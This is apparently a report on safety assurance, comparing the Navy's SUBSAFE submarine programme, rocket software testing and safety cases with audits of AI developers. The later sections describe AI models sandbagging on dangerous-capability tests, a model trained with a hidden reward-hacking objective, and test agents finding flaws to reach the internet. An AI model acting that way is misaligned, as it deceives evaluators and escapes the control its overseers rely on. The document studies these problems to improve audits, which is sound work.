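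Several groups checked the software, but none tested it with the values that would be used in flight. The manufacturer's simulation laboratory used the original, correct values. An independent contractor's Denver office used default values, while its Cleveland office reviewed the design, which contained the correct number. Quality-assurance staff confirmed that the sign-off report had the required signatures. After the loss, the laboratory and the Denver office found that their simulations would have revealed the error if they had used the flight values.

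Using the real values in those tests would probably have cost little more. Other realistic tests are expensive or dangerous. A refinery may have to stop production to test a shutdown system, and AI evaluators have accidentally let models attack real organisations.

AI developers face the same problem as the rocket engineers whenever they adjust a product. A company can make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself, by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They suggest that auditors record a statistical signature of the model they test and compare it with the signature of the model customers use. Auditors would still have to check the model's tools and filters.

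### SUBSAFE

The US Navy had a good test for defective pipe joints before it lost the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher*. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic method on 145 of them, provided this did not delay the vessel. They found 14 per cent substandard, which suggested that more than 400 of the 3,000 were bad. The Navy let *Thresher* sail anyway. On 10 April 1963, it sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard.

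Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, told Congress that his office thought at least one joint had failed and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). In its account, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air that should have emptied the ballast tanks. The exact cause remains unknown.

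Less than two months later, the Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. Its only aims are to keep the sea out and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy limits its strictest rules to the parts that matter to either aim. This keeps the extra work manageable, but it is safe only if somebody else looks after the remaining hazards. The *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), a joint study by NASA and the Navy, lists the offices responsible for reactors, weapons, fire and toxic materials.

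Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies only what it can support with "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable facts from observations, measurements or tests. Examples include a record of a weld, an X-ray of it and a pressure test. Without such evidence, the Navy refuses certification "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. It also does not accept a calculated probability of failure as a substitute. Anyone who later opens a certified system must record the work, test it and sign for it.

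Three separate authorities have to agree to a certification. Programme managers control cost and schedule, but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office audits both. Any of the three can stop a certification until the others resolve its objection. If managers had needed this agreement in 1963, somebody with no responsibility for *Thresher*'s schedule could have asked about the other 2,855 joints.

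SUBSAFE auditors check each new or overhauled submarine by examining a sample of its records and installed equipment. They also audit the organisations that do the work, and watch some of it in progress. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a typical team has 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths of them from other SUBSAFE sites. These visitors know the work well and take what they learn back to their own sites. But the team starts by assuming that the site complies, the same kind of assumption that Leveson criticises in safety cases. The demand for physical evidence probably limits the effect of this assumption.

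### How good is the record?

The Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years between 1915 and 1963 (Sullivan counts 16 losses, Leveson 15). It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had postponed the required inspections to get it back to sea sooner. The most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes, a hazard outside SUBSAFE's scope. No certified submarine had sunk when Leveson wrote, nearly 50 years after the programme began.

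The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes two world wars and much older designs. Leveson's list has only three losses between 1945 and the start of SUBSAFE, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy should have expected six or seven more in the next 40 years, and the chance of one or none would have been about 1 per cent. Safety evidently improved, but the equipment may have contributed as much as the audits, since the Navy also fitted levers for closing flooded pipes remotely and redesigned the system for emptying the ballast tanks.

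An accident tested the barriers themselves in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one of the crew. Despite heavy damage to the bow, the pressure hull held, the ballast system worked and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

SUBSAFE also came close to the complacency it was meant to prevent. Until 1986, the Navy audited individual submarines but not the organisations behind them, and staff assumed that a follow-up audit would find nothing. After several incidents with certified components, senior engineers reviewed the programme and found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy then began auditing every level, including headquarters, every two years.

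Physical evidence is also only as reliable as the person recording it. The metals laboratory director at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the fraud lasted 32 years and affected 30 submarines. Prosecutors did not mention SUBSAFE, but shipbuilders used the castings in hulls. The fraud ended after a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017.

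A second laboratory could have exposed the false results much sooner by retesting a few castings. If half the results were false, the chance that five randomly chosen castings all had true results was 1 in 32. The retests would have cost far less than the nearly $14 million the Navy had spent by 2022 assessing the parts and the risk.

### Would it work for a product that changes every month?

A submarine takes about five years to build, and the specification for each new class starts from earlier ones. The Navy therefore has decades of experience with the hazard and time to collect the evidence. It is also the customer, so it doesn't lose sales to a rival if a submarine is late. Even so, it skipped the inspections on *Scorpion* when the Cold War left it short of time.

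AI developers have no agreed equivalent of keeping the sea out, but a developer could make one narrow promise, such as that no model under test can reach the internet. The certificate would then cover everything between the model and the outside world, and any change to what it covers would cancel it. Before each test, someone would have to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and record the result. OpenAI's agents might still have reached Hugging Face, because they found flaws that earlier testing had missed. Unlike sea water, successive models may also get better at finding such flaws.

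NASA had an unusually good opportunity to learn from the Navy. It began studying the Navy's SUBSAFE program in August 2002, and 40 Navy staff attended briefings on shuttle safety at the Kennedy Space Center from 13 to 17 January 2003. Columbia launched on the 16th. NASA had not had time to adopt much, so the loss of Columbia is weak evidence about whether the Navy's methods transfer, but five months of exchanges about good practice had not yet changed how managers treated foam.

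### Arguments written to find danger

Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases" after the Nimrod accident so that writers would look for danger. He wanted to rid safety cases of faults such as obscure language, audits that covered only process, and "shelf-ware", documents that nobody used. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of his review by the consultancy Risktec, lists six principles for a risk case: it should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

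A shorter document that the aircrew helped to write should be easier to challenge, and it would probably cost less than one written by a consultant. It could still be wrong, and renaming it will not make its writer cautious if the customer wants approval. There is little evidence for judging this change, or safety cases in general.

A defeater is a stated reason why a safety claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. Listing defeaters beside the claim they challenge makes the search for danger more specific. The writer must then rule out each one with further evidence, change the claim, or leave the doubt visible.

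Suppose a plant claims that a shutdown valve will cut off the feed to a vessel within 10 seconds of a high-pressure alarm. Technicians have tested the valve every month for a year, and it has always closed in six or seven seconds. Most reviewers would accept that evidence. Now somebody adds a defeater: the technicians test the valve with the feed pump off, but in an emergency it would have to close against full flow.

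An engineer cannot determine this from the monthly records, so he or she calculates the force required. Closing the valve with no flow takes 8 kilonewtons, and closing it against the full pressure difference of 60 bar takes 14 kilonewtons. The motor supplies only 12 kilonewtons. If the force rises steadily with pressure, the valve will stall above 40 bar. The plant must now fit a stronger motor, ensure that the pump stops before the valve closes, or limit its claim to pressures up to 40 bar. All 12 test records are still accurate, but they support a much narrower claim than before.

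An AI model may score badly on a test of dangerous skills because it detected the test and performed below its ability. Developers often cannot currently rule this out. Reporting this possibility beside the score would at least stop readers from taking the score as proof that the model lacks those skills.

Writers who list objections to their own work can defeat the purpose by choosing weak ones that they know how to answer. It helps if somebody else, ideally an operator or a rival engineer, supplies the objections. Barkett and colleagues recommend a related exercise, the pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has gone wrong and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Neither method helps much against a danger that none of the participants can imagine. For example, the Boeing 787's analysts needed somebody to suggest that one failing battery cell could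 set off the next.

### Audits with a known answer

A director can test auditors by giving them something with a fault the director already knows about. Marks and colleagues did this with an AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train AI models using a reward model, which is software that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in such software, for example that it gives higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then began exploiting other errors that they had not rewarded it for exploiting. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the software, regardless of what the user wanted.

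Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They searched the data, studied patterns inside the model and tried to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not discover the objective.

This is encouraging evidence for deep access, but there were only four teams. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the least access. The training data also contained documents describing the scoring errors, which the teams could find. Such documents might not exist if a model developed an objective by accident. There was also no harmless model for comparison, so the exercise could not measure how often the same teams would raise a false alarm.

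A later exercise that included harmless models was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at AISI and elsewhere trained some of five models to perform badly on purpose, and the auditors could not reliably tell which. Training a model on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

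Other industries could use the same idea without endangering anyone. A refinery could slip an altered calculation into a set of files, or put a valve with a known defect on the test bench. If auditors found 12 of 20 planted faults, the director would have an imprecise but useful estimate of their detection rate: 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 81 per cent. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants them has to think of them first.

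### How much access buys how much confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors can see | Time and cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Answers from several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
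| 2, moderate | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training records, full safety cases, staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Everything inside the models, relevant internal messages, any process or decision they choose | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
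| 4, very high | All of this for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend limited assurance as the minimum for advanced AI and moderate assurance soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, if investment began quickly. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for moderate assurance, but its access to staff and narrow scope are closer to limited assurance.

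The scheme's best feature is that auditors would have to say what the audit could not detect. If they reported that three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new cyberattacks, they would also have to report that they had taken the company's word for much else. The labels may still mislead, because a hurried reader will remember "high assurance" and forget the exceptions. Nobody has yet measured how many hazards auditors find at each level, and planting faults for them to find would be a good way to do it. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

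Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, which seems to contradict the lesson of SUBSAFE, the Navy's narrow programme. They worry that an auditor will examine the best-behaved product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. A product may also be secure even though thieves can steal the model behind it. The Navy could keep SUBSAFE narrow because it had assigned the other hazards to other offices. An AI company that commissions several narrow audits needs a similar list showing who covers each hazard and which hazards nobody covers.

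### Making a finding count

People find it harder to explain away a bad result if they have already agreed what would count as bad. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measurements and pass marks before they see any results. On the Deepwater Horizon, such a record could have defined pressure in either pipe as a failed test. It could not have covered everything the crew might see, so auditors also need freedom to investigate surprises, which they should report separately from the planned tests. When auditing an AI company, they should also keep some test questions secret, because the company could otherwise train its model on them.

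Barkett and colleagues want managers to reply in writing when staff object to a decision, and the objection to go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release. Under that duty, the apparent silence after the two memos about Challenger's booster joint would have been a visible breach. The duty is worth having if someone with no stake in the schedule reads the reply and can reject it. Otherwise, a manager can write a poor reply and close the file, and the duty may only add paperwork.

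Companies have a better reason to object to publication, since a full audit report could help thieves or rivals. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the complete report to the board and, in some cases, regulators. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Anthropic and AISI have also tried secure hardware that hides the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the company, though only with small systems that were not in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

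Publishing a warning may not remove the hazard, so Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the power to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Their proposal is untested in AI. SUBSAFE's three authorities have this power over certification, but the Navy's most senior officer approved *Scorpion*'s reduced overhaul, so the power depends on what leaders do when time is short.

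False alarms can be expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, auditors failed 150, but only 60 of those had the hazard. If every failure stopped work at a cost of €1 million, the stops would cost €150 million. Suppose each dangerous site had a 1 in 100 chance a year of an explosion costing €500 million. Fixing all 60 would save an expected €300 million a year, not counting any deaths. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, fixing them would save only €3 million a year, and the owners would have good reason to ask for a quick second test before shutting anything down.
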